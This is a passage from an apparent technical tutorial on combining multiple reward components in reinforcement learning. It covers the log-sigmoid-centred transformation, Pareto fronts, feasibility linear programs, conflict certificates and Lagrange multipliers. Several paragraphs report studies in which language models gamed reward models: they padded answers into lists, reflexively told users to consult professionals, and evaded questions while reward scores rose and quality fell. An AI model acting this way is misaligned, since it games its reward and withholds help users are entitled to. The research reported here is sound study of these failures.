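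The average of the minimum can never be higher than the minimum of the averages. In each delivery, the lower of the two scores is at most the speed score, so its average is at most the average speed score. The same is true of care. A robot with a high average minimum must therefore have high averages on both components, but high averages on both don't guarantee a high average minimum.

With the all-or-nothing formula, averaging the scores before applying the formula can be either stricter or more lenient than averaging afterwards. For example, a robot that scores (3, 3) on nine deliveries out of ten and (0, 0) on the tenth has a joint satisfaction rate of 90%. But each of its scores averages 2.7, so it misses both thresholds if the averaging comes first.

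The average number of thresholds met per episode is the sum of the rates at which the strategy meets each requirement, so it does not show how often the strategy meets them together. Suppose a robot scores (4, 4) on half of its deliveries and (0, 0) on the other half. Its average count is 1, the same as the coin flip's, although it meets both requirements half the time and the coin flip never does.

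Combining scores within each episode makes learning harder when rewards arrive over many steps. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the value of what follows. This works for a sum of rewards, but the minimum of two totals cannot be split this way. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the right action depends on past rewards. A system can finish an episode by collecting either (4, 4) or (0, 5), and its reward is the lower of its two totals. If it has already collected (3, 3), the first option brings the totals to (7, 7) and the second to (3, 8), so the first is better, by 7 to 3. If it has already collected (5, 0), the totals would be (9, 4) or (5, 5), so the second is better, by 5 to 4.

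Applying the formula at every step and adding up the results does not solve the problem. If the rewards are (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, the minimum is 0 both times, even though the totals are (3, 3). Partly for such reasons, reinforcement learning research had mostly used SER, and Hayes and colleagues described ESR as extensively understudied. The difficulty often does not arise with language models, because many training set-ups score only the finished response. Each episode then has one reward vector, and the designer can combine its components directly.

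### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

A product of probabilities has a clearer meaning than a product of arbitrary scores because, if the judgements are independent, it is the probability that all of them are favourable. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to derive a way of combining rewards learned from people's preferences.

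Their starting point is a common kind of reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

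The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. Only differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged.

Wang and colleagues first choose a reference response for each prompt and define a response as good if a person would prefer it to the reference. If the reference has reward r_ref, the probability that a response y is good is σ(r(y) − r_ref). Subtracting r_ref "centres" the reward and removes the arbitrary constant.

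The next step is to state what training should achieve. It begins with an existing language model, which gives each response y a probability π₀(y). Wang and colleagues want a new model that produces what the old one would produce, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities should be proportional to

π₀(y) × P(y is good).

One could get the same distribution by sampling responses from the old model and keeping each with the probability that it is good.

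Ordinary training maximises a reward u(y) minus a penalty for moving away from the old model. The penalty is a strength λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A known result is that the best possible model under this objective has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/λ).

If λ = 1, the two expressions match when u(y) is the logarithm of P(y is good). For other values of λ, the target raises P(y is good) to the power 1/λ, and the same u(y) works. The reward for training should therefore be

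u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. Well below the reference, u(y) rises by almost one point for each point of r(y). Above it, the curve flattens out towards a maximum of 0. If people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on the raw reward with λ = 1 multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about ten. After the transformation, the factor is only 1.01. This is more sensible because a learned reward model can hardly tell two such responses apart.

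For several properties, the goal becomes a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂(y) − r₂_ref) + …

Adding the transformed rewards has the effect of multiplying probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' example, people prefer response A to the references at a rate of 0.9 on each of two properties, and they prefer response B at rates of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards relative to the references are 2.20 on each property for A, and −0.20 and 4.60 for B. Both pairs add up to about 4.39, so a raw sum ranks A and B equally. After the transformation, A's probability of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and B's is 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. Training with λ = 1 therefore favours A by about 1.8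 to 1.

A smaller penalty makes the preference stronger. With λ = 0.1, the ratio is 1.8 to the tenth power, or roughly 400 to 1. Wang and colleagues used values of λ of about 0.1 or less when they trained on the transformed sum.

As with any product, a high rate on one property can still partly make up for a low rate on another. Rates of 0.5 and 1 give 0.50, for example, which is higher than the 0.49 from rates of 0.7 and 0.7. But no factor can be more than 1, so a response's combined probability can never be higher than its lowest factor.

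The courier's scores don't come from human comparisons, but we can still apply the formula by using the threshold of 3 as the reference for each score. Middling is one point above both references, so its reward is log σ(1) + log σ(1) ≈ −0.63. Fast is seven points above the speed reference and three below the care reference, so its reward is about −3.05. Careful gets the same reward. One more point of care would raise Fast's reward by 0.92, while one more point of speed would raise it by less than 0.001. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, the formula rewards a robot for getting closer to meeting a requirement it fails.

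The references also serve in place of weights. Lowering the reference for one property makes its curve flatten earlier, so training concentrates on the others. If a reference is too low, learning stops too soon, and if it is far too high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but that the model can achieve, and by default they use the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for the same prompt.

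### When judgements are not independent

Going from one property to several requires assuming that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. Helpful responses can still be more harmful in general, as long as the judgements of any one response don't depend on each other. Wang and colleagues say that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements interact.

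The assumption fails if both judgements depend on how a person reads the response. Suppose someone asks how to open a lock without a key and gets a moderately detailed answer. Half of the judges think it has enough detail to open the lock, so they find it helpful but harmful. The other half think it is too vague, so they find it harmless but useless. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25 for both together, but no judge thinks the answer is both helpful and harmless.

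The formula can also underestimate joint approval. If two reward models measure nearly the same property, as with accuracy and truthfulness, and 80% of judges approve a response on each, then almost 80% may approve it on both. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and training gives too much weight to the property because it is counted twice.

### Training for helpful and harmless responses

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, in which people compared responses for helpfulness (44,000 examples) and harmlessness (42,000). They trained the reward models on half of each training set and the language model on the other half. The models were small even for 2024, with 220 million parameters in each reward model and PaLM-2-XXS as the language model.

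In the experiments that used one reward at a time, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model used as a judge. It also produced fewer very low rewards and fewer suspiciously high ones.

Models trained on the raw rewards learned shortcuts that the reward models scored highly. For helpfulness, they tended to format answers as lists. For harmlessness, they often told the user to consult a doctor, a lawyer or another professional. Wang and colleagues noticed the harmlessness shortcut when they looked for common themes in one heavily trained model's responses. They then counted the responses that contained any of seven words, including "therapist" and "police". Both shortcuts were much less common after training on the transformed rewards. The word count is a crude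 measure because advice to see a doctor is sometimes right, but it is still useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

To train for both properties, they added the two transformed rewards without weights. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported only the one that did best. They also tried a method without training, which draws up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. The baseline's best helpfulness weight was 0.6 for training and 0.5 for selection.

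A response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum in both set-ups. Under selection, and when training stayed close to the starting model, there was little room to exploit errors in the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there mainly to the "and" effect. The transformed sum also more often produced responses with two similar rewards, whereas the weighted sum tended to produce one high and one low. With more training, the weighted sum's win rate fell as the model exploited errors in the reward models, and the gap grew.

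This exploitation was worse with the raw sum than with a single reward. Training pushed the model toward very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. The model then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep its helpfulness score up.

An ablation on the helpfulness task tested whether both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected in theory, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt gave worse results than the baseline.

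The measure of success is a conjunction, so it fairly tests the method's aim. But the model that scored the wins had learned from the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. The comparison was also only with weighted sums, so it doesn't show whether, for example, adding log-probabilities works better than taking a minimum.

### Later tests and alternatives

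In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) based a similar curve on economics instead of probability. Economists often assume that a first loaf of bread is worth far more than a hundredth. In the same way, the transformed reward falls steeply below a threshold and grows ever more slowly above it. With the settings that worked best in their experiment, a reward of −3 becomes −6, and a reward of 3 becomes about 1.4.

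They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on the same Anthropic data, but transformed only the harmlessness reward. A larger model judged the responses. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness against a model trained on a plain sum. If ties count as half a win, the harmlessness figure is 61%. Removing the steeper penalty below the threshold severely reduced helpfulness, because the model often evaded the question. Removing the flattening above the threshold changed the results only slightly.

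However, the baseline gave both rewards the same weight, while the transformation doubled the penalty for harmful responses. Some of the gain could come from giving harmlessness more weight, and a comparison with several weighted sums, like Wang and colleagues', would have shown whether it did. In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested, enough helpfulness can also still offset any amount of harm. Because the helpfulness reward is not transformed, six extra points of helpfulness cancel a harmlessness score of −3.

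In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the LSC transformation itself, though with a single reward. They trained Gemma2-2B on a different dataset and compared the results with the starting model, so a 50% win rate means no change. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, the model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons and the LSC model won 47.6%, after correcting for answer length. On MT-Bench, however, the LSC model scored 4.8, above the starting model's 4.6. The transformation thus prevented most of the damage but not all of it, and in this set-up the reward kept rising during training while the quality of the responses fell.

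Fu and colleagues' own method had a 70.8% win rate on the first benchmark. It uses the sigmoid without the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. They argue that very large positive or negative rewards make training unstable.

Fu and colleagues did not combine several rewards in this comparison, and it isn't obvious how to extend their method to do so. Adding the sigmoids gives the expected number of properties on which a response is good, which is a softer version of counting how many thresholds it meets. But a response with probabilities of 0 and 1 then ties with one that has 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the sigmoids gives a high reward only when every property is likely to be good, but it provides little signal when several scores are low. If a response is three points below the reference on two properties, improving one of them by a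 point raises the product by only 0.003, while it raises the sum of the sigmoids' logarithms by 0.92.

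## Why no strategy is best on every component

In most tasks, no strategy scores highest on every component. The designer can't change this by choosing a different formula for combining the scores, because a formula only ranks the strategies that exist.

Two strategies can be compared without a formula when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. If the courier robot had a fourth strategy, Clumsy, with scores of (3, 2), Middling would dominate it with (4, 4), and anyone who prefers higher scores would drop Clumsy. A strategy is Pareto-optimal if no other strategy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal strategies make up the Pareto front. Fast, Careful and Middling are all Pareto-optimal among the robot's basic strategies, because switching from any one to another loses speed or care.

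A Pareto-optimal strategy can still be unacceptable. Fast, for example, misses the care threshold. A strategy with scores of (3, 3) would meet both thresholds even though Middling dominates it. But if at least one strategy in a finite problem meets all the thresholds, some Pareto-optimal strategy does too, because a dominating strategy is at least as good on every component.

The more components there are, the less often one strategy dominates another. If strategies' scores on different components were unrelated, then with two components, one strategy would dominate the other in half of all comparisons. With 15 components, roughly the number of rules in nuTonomy's production code, this would happen in one comparison in 16,384. Real components are seldom unrelated, so these figures are only a rough guide.

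### When one strategy can be best on everything

The ideal point, which is (10, 10) for the courier, combines the best value on each component. The argument that strategies usually cannot reach it has three premises:

1. Each component has its own set of best strategies, which are those with the highest value on it.
2. A strategy reaches the ideal point exactly when it belongs to all of these sets.
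3. The components usually depend on the same actions, time or resources, so the choices that are best for one component cost something on another.

It follows that the sets usually have no member in common, and then no strategy reaches the ideal point.

Premise 1 holds in a finite problem because, as Roijers and colleagues note, each reward taken alone has at least one optimal strategy. Premise 2 follows from the definitions. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, an empirical claim that has to be checked for each task.

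Hayes and colleagues describe several tasks where no strategy is best on every component. Reservoir operators store water in winter and spring so that farmers can irrigate later, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood its shores. On a wind farm, the front turbines leave less wind for those behind them. Turning the front rotors slightly away from the wind steers their wake aside and can raise the farm's total output, but it also puts more stress on the rotors' parts.

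In *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, Barrett and Narayanan (2008) imagine a guinea pig that runs through a maze to one of four stashes of food. Location 1 has the most hay and Location 2 has the most carrot. The experimenter takes the animal out after it eats one stash, so it cannot get both the most hay and the most carrot. If it could visit all four stashes in one run, this conflict would disappear.

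Components can still conflict when a system is able to collect everything. In another of Barrett and Narayanan's examples, a system gathers two resources on a grid and can carry both at once. But detours delay the rewards, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes later rewards worth less. Two squares also carry a 10% risk of attack. Each of six strategies was best for some weighting of the two resources and the attacks.

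Premise 3 also has exceptions. Components can improve together, as when a shorter route saves a robot both time and battery charge. They can also depend on separate decisions. If the courier's driving determines its speed and its words at the door determine a politeness score, combining the best driving with the best greeting gives a strategy that is best on both. A single strategy is also more likely to be best on every component when one component has many best strategies. For example, thousands of routes may avoid every collision, and the fastest route may be one of them.

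Checking the components in pairs can't establish that one strategy is best on all of them. Suppose three strategies have the value vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any two components share a best strategy, but no strategy is best on all three.

### Reaching every threshold is a separate question

A strategy may reach every threshold even when no strategy can maximise every component, though people often treat these as the same question. In the courier example, no strategy reaches (10, 10), but Middling meets both thresholds of 3.

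The ideal point still provides a quick check, because no strategy can meet a threshold that is above it on any component. But thresholds below the ideal point can still conflict with each other. The courier can average 6 for speed by choosing Fast on 60% of deliveries, or 6 for care by choosing Careful on 60%, but it cannot do both.

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) illustrates this with a small system that has two target states. One strategy reaches the first target with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. Another reaches them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Every other strategy gives a pair of probabilities on the line between these two, so the probabilities always add up to 1. No strategy can therefore meet thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 together, although each can be met alone. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 can be met together,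 but only with some randomness. Neither of the first two strategies meets both, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

Forejt and colleagues divide these questions into three kinds of query: achievability queries, to determine whether some strategy meets all the thresholds; numerical queries, to find the best value of one component while the others meet their thresholds; and Pareto queries, to find the whole front. For example, the answer to a numerical query is 0.3 for the highest probability of reaching the first target while keeping the probability of reaching the second at 0.7 or more.

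The questions about maximising and about thresholds are the same if every component is a yes/no check. Suppose the courier gets 1 on a component for a score of at least 3, and 0 otherwise. Fast then has the value vector (1, 0), Careful has (0, 1) and Middling has (1, 1), which is the new ideal point. So whether any strategy is best on every component depends partly on how the designer writes the components. The original scores conflict because they keep rewarding the courier for speed and care beyond what is required.

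### Testing whether thresholds are feasible

A designer can check the thresholds by hand when there are three strategies, but a larger problem needs a systematic test. If there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, the designer can use a linear program to check whether a set of thresholds is feasible on average. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves these efficiently.

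The unknowns are the discounted visits x(s, a) to each combination of a state s and an action a. They have to satisfy three conditions:

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action
- Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s
- Σ rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ cᵢ for every component i

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′, and rᵢ is the reward on component i. The sum with P runs over all s′ and a′, and the sum with rᵢ runs over all states and actions. The middle equation requires the visits to be consistent, since the system can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from a state one step earlier. The factor γ accounts for that extra step. The last line requires each component to reach its threshold.

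In Alice's two-state world, the balance equations fix the total visits to the first state at 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 5.26 and to the second at 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74. Miura's thresholds also require between 2 and 8 visits to action B. Choosing B only in the second state gives 4.74, so the thresholds can be met.

Any solution also provides a strategy. In each state, the system picks an action with probability

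x(s, a) ÷ (the total of x over all actions in state s).

If a state has no visits, the strategy can choose any action there. Suppose the software returns 2.63 visits to each action in Alice's first state and 2.37 to each action in her second. The strategy then picks A or B with equal probability in every state. This meets both thresholds, but it is the random behaviour that Alice had no way to exclude.

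*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) presents a version of this test for the probabilities of reaching given states, without discounting. Forejt and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also reduced the discounted case to a linear program.

Extra components add little to the size of the linear program. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 balance equations, and each component adds one inequality. Requirements about whether an event happens at least once in an episode enlarge the program more, because the state has to record which events have already happened. In Forejt and colleagues' construction, ten such events can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

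If the program has a solution, the resulting strategy may need to act at random, which the designer may not want to allow. If it has no solution, that also rules out deterministic strategies and strategies with memory, because their visits have to balance in the same way.

### A certificate of conflict

If the thresholds are infeasible, there is a short proof of it. Somebody has to find weights w₁ to w_d, none of them negative, such that every strategy satisfies

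w₁V₁ + … + w_dV_d < w₁c₁ + … + w_dc_d.

With these weights, every strategy's weighted sum of values is below the weighted sum of the thresholds. The weights are a certificate of conflict, a proof that no strategy meets every threshold. A strategy that did would have Vᵢ ≥ cᵢ on each component, so its weighted sum would be at least as high as that of the thresholds.

Weights of ½ and ½ are enough to show that no strategy for the courier averages at least 6 on both components. Fast and Careful each have a weighted sum of 5, and Middling has 4. A mixed strategy's weighted sum is an average of these numbers, so it is at most 5. Meeting both thresholds would require a weighted sum of at least 6.

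Such weights exist for every infeasible set of thresholds in a finite problem. The combinations of thresholds that some strategy can meet form a closed convex region, and a flat boundary can separate any point outside such a region from it. The weights give the direction of that boundary. They are never negative, because lowering a threshold never makes it harder to meet, so the region extends downwards without limit on every component. With a negative weight, points far down in the region would have arbitrarily high weighted sums, so the boundary could not keep the whole region on one side.

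The certificate also limits how a designer can repair the thresholds. With equal weights, a strategy can meet the courier's two thresholds only if they add up to at most 10. Thresholds of (7, 3) do, and the robot can meet them by choosing Fast on 70% of deliveries. Thresholds of (11, −1) also add up to 10, but no strategy can meet them because none averages more than 10 for speed. The certificate for that conflict has weights of 1 for speed and 0 for the other component. When a component has a weight of zero, relaxing its threshold alone cannot remove the conflict.

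Baier and colleagues want certificates partly because verification software has itself contained bugs. Their certificates of infeasibility include one extra number for each state, which is an upper limit on the weighted reward obtainable from there. With discounting, these limits U(s) have to satisfy

U(s) ≥ Σ wᵢrᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

for every state and action. If they do, no strategy can earn more than U(s) from state s. Someone who distrusts the software can check each inequality separately, then confirm that the limit for the starting state is below the weighted sum of the thresholds.

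Forejt and colleagues find the weights by solving a series of ordinary single-reward problems, which was up to 150 times faster than linear programming in their benchmarks. For the courier, the method could begin by putting all the weight on speed, which finds Fast, and then all the weight on care, which finds Careful. If the thresholds are (3, 3), the search ends there, because a coin flip between the two strategies averages (5, 5). If they are (6, 6), no mixture of Fast and Careful meets them, so the method tries new weights. With weights of ½ and ½, the best weighted sum is 5, which is below 6, so no strategy can meet both thresholds.

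Baier and colleagues remarked that it was not obvious how to get an easily checked certificate from this method when the thresholds are feasible. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) later modified an algorithm of this kind so that it returns a certificate whether or not the thresholds are feasible.

The certificate shows that no strategy meets the thresholds on average. It follows that no strategy meets them in every episode, because one that did would also meet them on average. But a strategy could still meet them in most episodes. One that scored (7, 7) on 80% of deliveries and (0, 0) on the rest would average only 5.6 on each component, but it would still reach (6, 6) on 80% of deliveries.

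### Strategies that no weights select

In the run with thresholds of (3, 3), Forejt and colleagues' method never finds Middling because it uses weighted sums, and Middling never has the highest weighted sum, even though neither Fast nor Careful dominates it. The method gives the right answer about averages, but the mixture it returns misses a threshold on every delivery.

The guinea pig's maze has a less obvious case. Location 1 offers (1, 0) in hay and carrot, Location 2 offers (0, 1), Location 3 offers (0.6, 0.6) and Location 4 offers (0.7, 0.4). No other single location is at least as good as Location 4 on both foods. If hay has weight w and carrot has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w for Location 1, 0.6 for Location 3 and 0.4 + 0.3w for Location 4. Location 4 beats Location 3 only if w is above 0.67, and beats Location 1 only if w is below 0.57, so no weighting makes it the best.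 It comes closest at w = 0.6, where it scores 0.58 and the other two score 0.6.

Barrett and Narayanan conclude that an optimal guinea pig would never go to Location 4, which is correct if the animal's preferences are a weighted sum, as they assume. But an animal that needs at least 0.65 of hay and 0.35 of carrot on every run has to go there, because every other location provides too little of one of the two.

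Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with the same problem. It can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with the other, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if it would not be the most profitable site at any prices for the two minerals.

### What mixing changes

Suppose the courier uses a mixed strategy, choosing Fast with probability p and Careful otherwise. Its averages are then 10p for speed and 10(1 − p) for care, so varying p from 0 to 1 produces every point on the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0). More generally, mixing two strategies can produce any average on the line segment between their value vectors, so the set of average value vectors is convex.

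Middling is then no longer Pareto-optimal on average, because the coin flip averages (5, 5), which dominates it. The same happens to Location 4, because a guinea pig that goes to Location 1 on a quarter of its runs and to Location 3 on the rest averages 0.7 of hay and 0.45 of carrot.

The weighted sum therefore still works for averages, because every Pareto-optimal point of a convex region has the highest weighted sum for some weights. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) proves that, for requirements on the probabilities of events, the front consists of flat faces whose corners are achieved by strategies with finite descriptions. In the paper's basic case, these strategies need neither randomness nor memory. A designer can therefore find the corners with weighted sums and reach the rest of the front by mixing the corner strategies.

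Roijers and colleagues point out that the mixture has to combine neighbouring corners. A guinea pig that alternated at random between Locations 1 and 2 would average (0.5, 0.5), which is worse on both components than Location 3's (0.6, 0.6).

Choosing between strategies by coin flip doesn't help if the requirements apply to each episode, because every episode still ends in an outcome that was already available. Even when they apply to averages, the people affected may reject the randomness. Roijers and colleagues suggest that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

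Some systems can alternate within an episode instead. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982), in which a system chooses at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) has a value of (10, 10). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has a value of about (15.8, 14.2) in every episode, without any randomness. Alternating dominates always choosing (1, 1) whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, but the system has to remember which reward it chose last.

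Weighted sums have another weakness that mixing doesn't remove. With equal weights, Fast, Careful and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 5. If the thresholds are (4.5, 4.5), the robot has to choose Fast for 45% to 55% of deliveries, but those mixtures score no higher than Fast alone. Any other weights make either Fast or Careful the single best strategy. Roijers and colleagues prove more generally that, for any weights, at least one strategy without randomness is among the best. A system trained on the weighted sum may therefore learn a strategy without randomness even when only a mixture meets the requirements.

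Such a system is also hard to steer by adjusting the weights. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the weight on a power station's output does not necessarily double the output. For the courier, raising the weight on care from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the best strategy at (10, 0), while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best strategy to (0, 10).

### Where conflicts come from

When a system does not meet all its requirements at once, the cause may be the requirements, the environment, the thresholds or the learner. Each cause needs a different fix, and the feasibility test and the certificate help tell them apart.

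Requirements are contradictory if no environment would allow a system to meet them all. For example, an answer of at most 50 words cannot include a 60-word quotation. In Alice's world, a designer could mistakenly ask for at least 8 uses of action B and at most 2. One component is the number of uses and the other is its negative, so the thresholds are 8 and −2. The components always add up to 0, but meeting both thresholds would require a sum of at least 6. Weights of 1 and 1 are therefore a certificate of the conflict, and checking it requires no knowledge of how the states are connected. A conflict that can be proved from the definitions of the components alone is a contradiction, and at least one requirement has to change.

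The courier's conflict at (6, 6) depends on what the robot can do. If better suspension gave it a new strategy with scores of (7, 7), the equal weights would no longer prove a conflict, because the best weighted sum would be 7. A designer can check whether a conflict comes from a limit of the environment by repeating the feasibility test with one restriction relaxed at a time, such as the deadline, the battery capacity or the set of available actions. If the thresholds become feasible, that restriction was part of the cause.

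A badly set threshold can produce the same certificate as a limit of the environment, so it is not always possible to tell them apart mathematically. The designer then has to ask the people who wanted the requirement what they need. If parcels arrive undamaged whenever the care score is at least 3, a threshold of 6 is unnecessarily high and can be lowered to 3 without losing anything customers value. Other mistakes are easier to see. Suppose somebody wants Alice's system to take action B at least 20 times in its first 100 steps and therefore sets a threshold of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of that component can never exceed 10, even if the system takes action B at every step. Any threshold above the ideal point is worth checking for this kind of error.

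The remaining possibility is that the thresholds are feasible but the system has not learned to meet them. Its training reward may be a weighted sum that never favours the right strategy, its design may not allow randomness or memory where the task needs them, or training may have ended too early. Finding one strategy that meets every threshold proves that the problem lies in how the system was designed or trained. That strategy could come from the linear program, an older controller or a human operator, as long as the person had the same information and actions available.

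Failed training runs are only weak evidence that no strategy works. If a hundred runs with equal weights never get above 5, then 5 may be the limit, or every run may have got stuck at the same local optimum. A certificate requires an upper limit that holds for every strategy, including those nobody has tried. For a large neural network, such as a language model, the state space is normally far too big for the linear program, so a designer may have neither a strategy that works nor a proof that none exists.

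## Choosing a strategy when components conflict

When no strategy is best on every component, someone has to decide how much of one component to give up for another. The designer can make this decision before training, by fixing weights, thresholds or an order of priority, or leave it to whoever operates the finished system. After working on several methods, Roy (2024) concludes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that none suits every application.

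### Tuning the weights by hand

The usual method is trial and error. A designer gives each component a weight, trains a system on the weighted sum, watches what it does, and changes the weights if the behaviour is wrong. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well this works as the number of requirements grows. Their task comes from video games, where developers would like to train the characters that players meet. A character has to cross an arena to a goal while meeting up to three requirements: to look at a marker 90% of the time, to stay out of lava 99% of the time, and to avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward at each step is

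R − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (no energy).

R is 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small amount for getting closer to it. Each bracket is 1 if the character is breaking that requirement and 0 otherwise. If a weight is too low, the character ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the character neglects the goal.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one system per combination for three million steps. When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven runs met it, and many also did well at reaching the goal, because looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking. The lava requirement interferes much more. With the marker and lava requirements together, only two of 49 runs met both and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did, after about a billion training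 steps in total.

Other weights might still have worked, since seven values spread over a hundredfold range leave wide gaps, and longer training might also have helped. The requirements were compatible, because the researchers' method later met these three and two more in the same arena. A designer with only the 343 failed runs could not have known that, since infeasible thresholds would have produced much the same failures.

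### Letting the algorithm adjust the weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the thresholds before training, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training. Each adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ.

Suppose the courier company wants the highest average speed with an average care score of at least 3. Speed is then the component to maximise, and care has a multiplier. Starting from λ = 0, the algorithm repeats three steps:

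1. Find the strategy with the highest value of speed + λ × care.
2. Measure that strategy's average care score.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (3 − average care), or with 0 if the result is negative.

The step size η is a small positive number. If care is below its threshold, λ rises and care counts for more in the next round. If care is above the threshold, λ falls and speed counts for relatively more.

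For a given multiplier λ, Fast scores 10, Careful scores 10λ and Middling scores 4 + 4λ. When λ is below 1, Fast scores highest, and its care score of 0 pushes λ up. When λ is above 1, Careful scores highest, and its care score of 10 pushes λ down. So λ settles around 1, where Fast, Careful and all mixtures of the two tie at 10 and Middling scores 8.

The same multiplier proves what the best possible speed is. For any strategy that meets the care threshold, λ × (care − 3) is at least zero, so

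speed ≤ speed + λ × (care − 3).

With λ = 1, the right side is speed + care − 3. No strategy has a speed and care that add up to more than 10, so the right side is at most 7. A robot that chooses Fast for 70% of deliveries and Careful for 30% averages a speed of 7 and a care of 3, so no strategy with a care of at least 3 can be faster. Other multipliers give weaker limits, such as 8.5 for λ = 0.5 and 14 for λ = 2.

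The multiplier also measures how much speed is lost as the care threshold rises. At λ = 1, raising the threshold by one point lowers the best average speed by one point, so a threshold of 4 would reduce that speed to 6. A company that finds this loss too large can reconsider the threshold, which is easier to discuss than a weight.

But (7, 3) is only the mixture's average score. If the company wants a score of at least 3 on both components in each delivery, the mixture fails every time and Middling always succeeds. Middling would also be the best choice if the robot had to use the same basic strategy for every delivery, since Fast misses the care threshold and Careful is slower than Middling. No multiplier selects Middling, because for any fixed λ the method maximises a weighted sum, and Middling never has the highest one.

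*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that, in theory, the multipliers give an exact solution to constrained problems in general. Searching through strategies directly is difficult because that problem is not convex, but the search for multipliers is convex and has one dimension per constraint. For the courier, the multipliers give the best average speed, which is 7. However, the robot can't work out how often to choose Fast from λ = 1 alone, because every mixture scores the same at that value.

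### Why the learner can swing between strategies

That tie keeps a learner that uses one unmixed strategy at a time from settling on either one. With a step size of 0.1, each round of Fast raises λ by 0.3 and each round of Careful lowers it by 0.7. Starting from 0, λ reaches 1.2 after four rounds of Fast. The robot then switches to Careful, λ drops to 0.5, and the robot switches back to Fast. If ties go to Fast, the pattern soon repeats every ten rounds, with seven rounds of Fast and three of Careful.

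Over all of training, the robot has therefore used exactly the right mixture, but it ends with the strategy from the last round, which is either Fast or Careful. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1 but doesn't stop the switches. A neural network that gives each action a probability changes more gradually, but its probability of choosing Fast can still rise and fall around 70% without settling.

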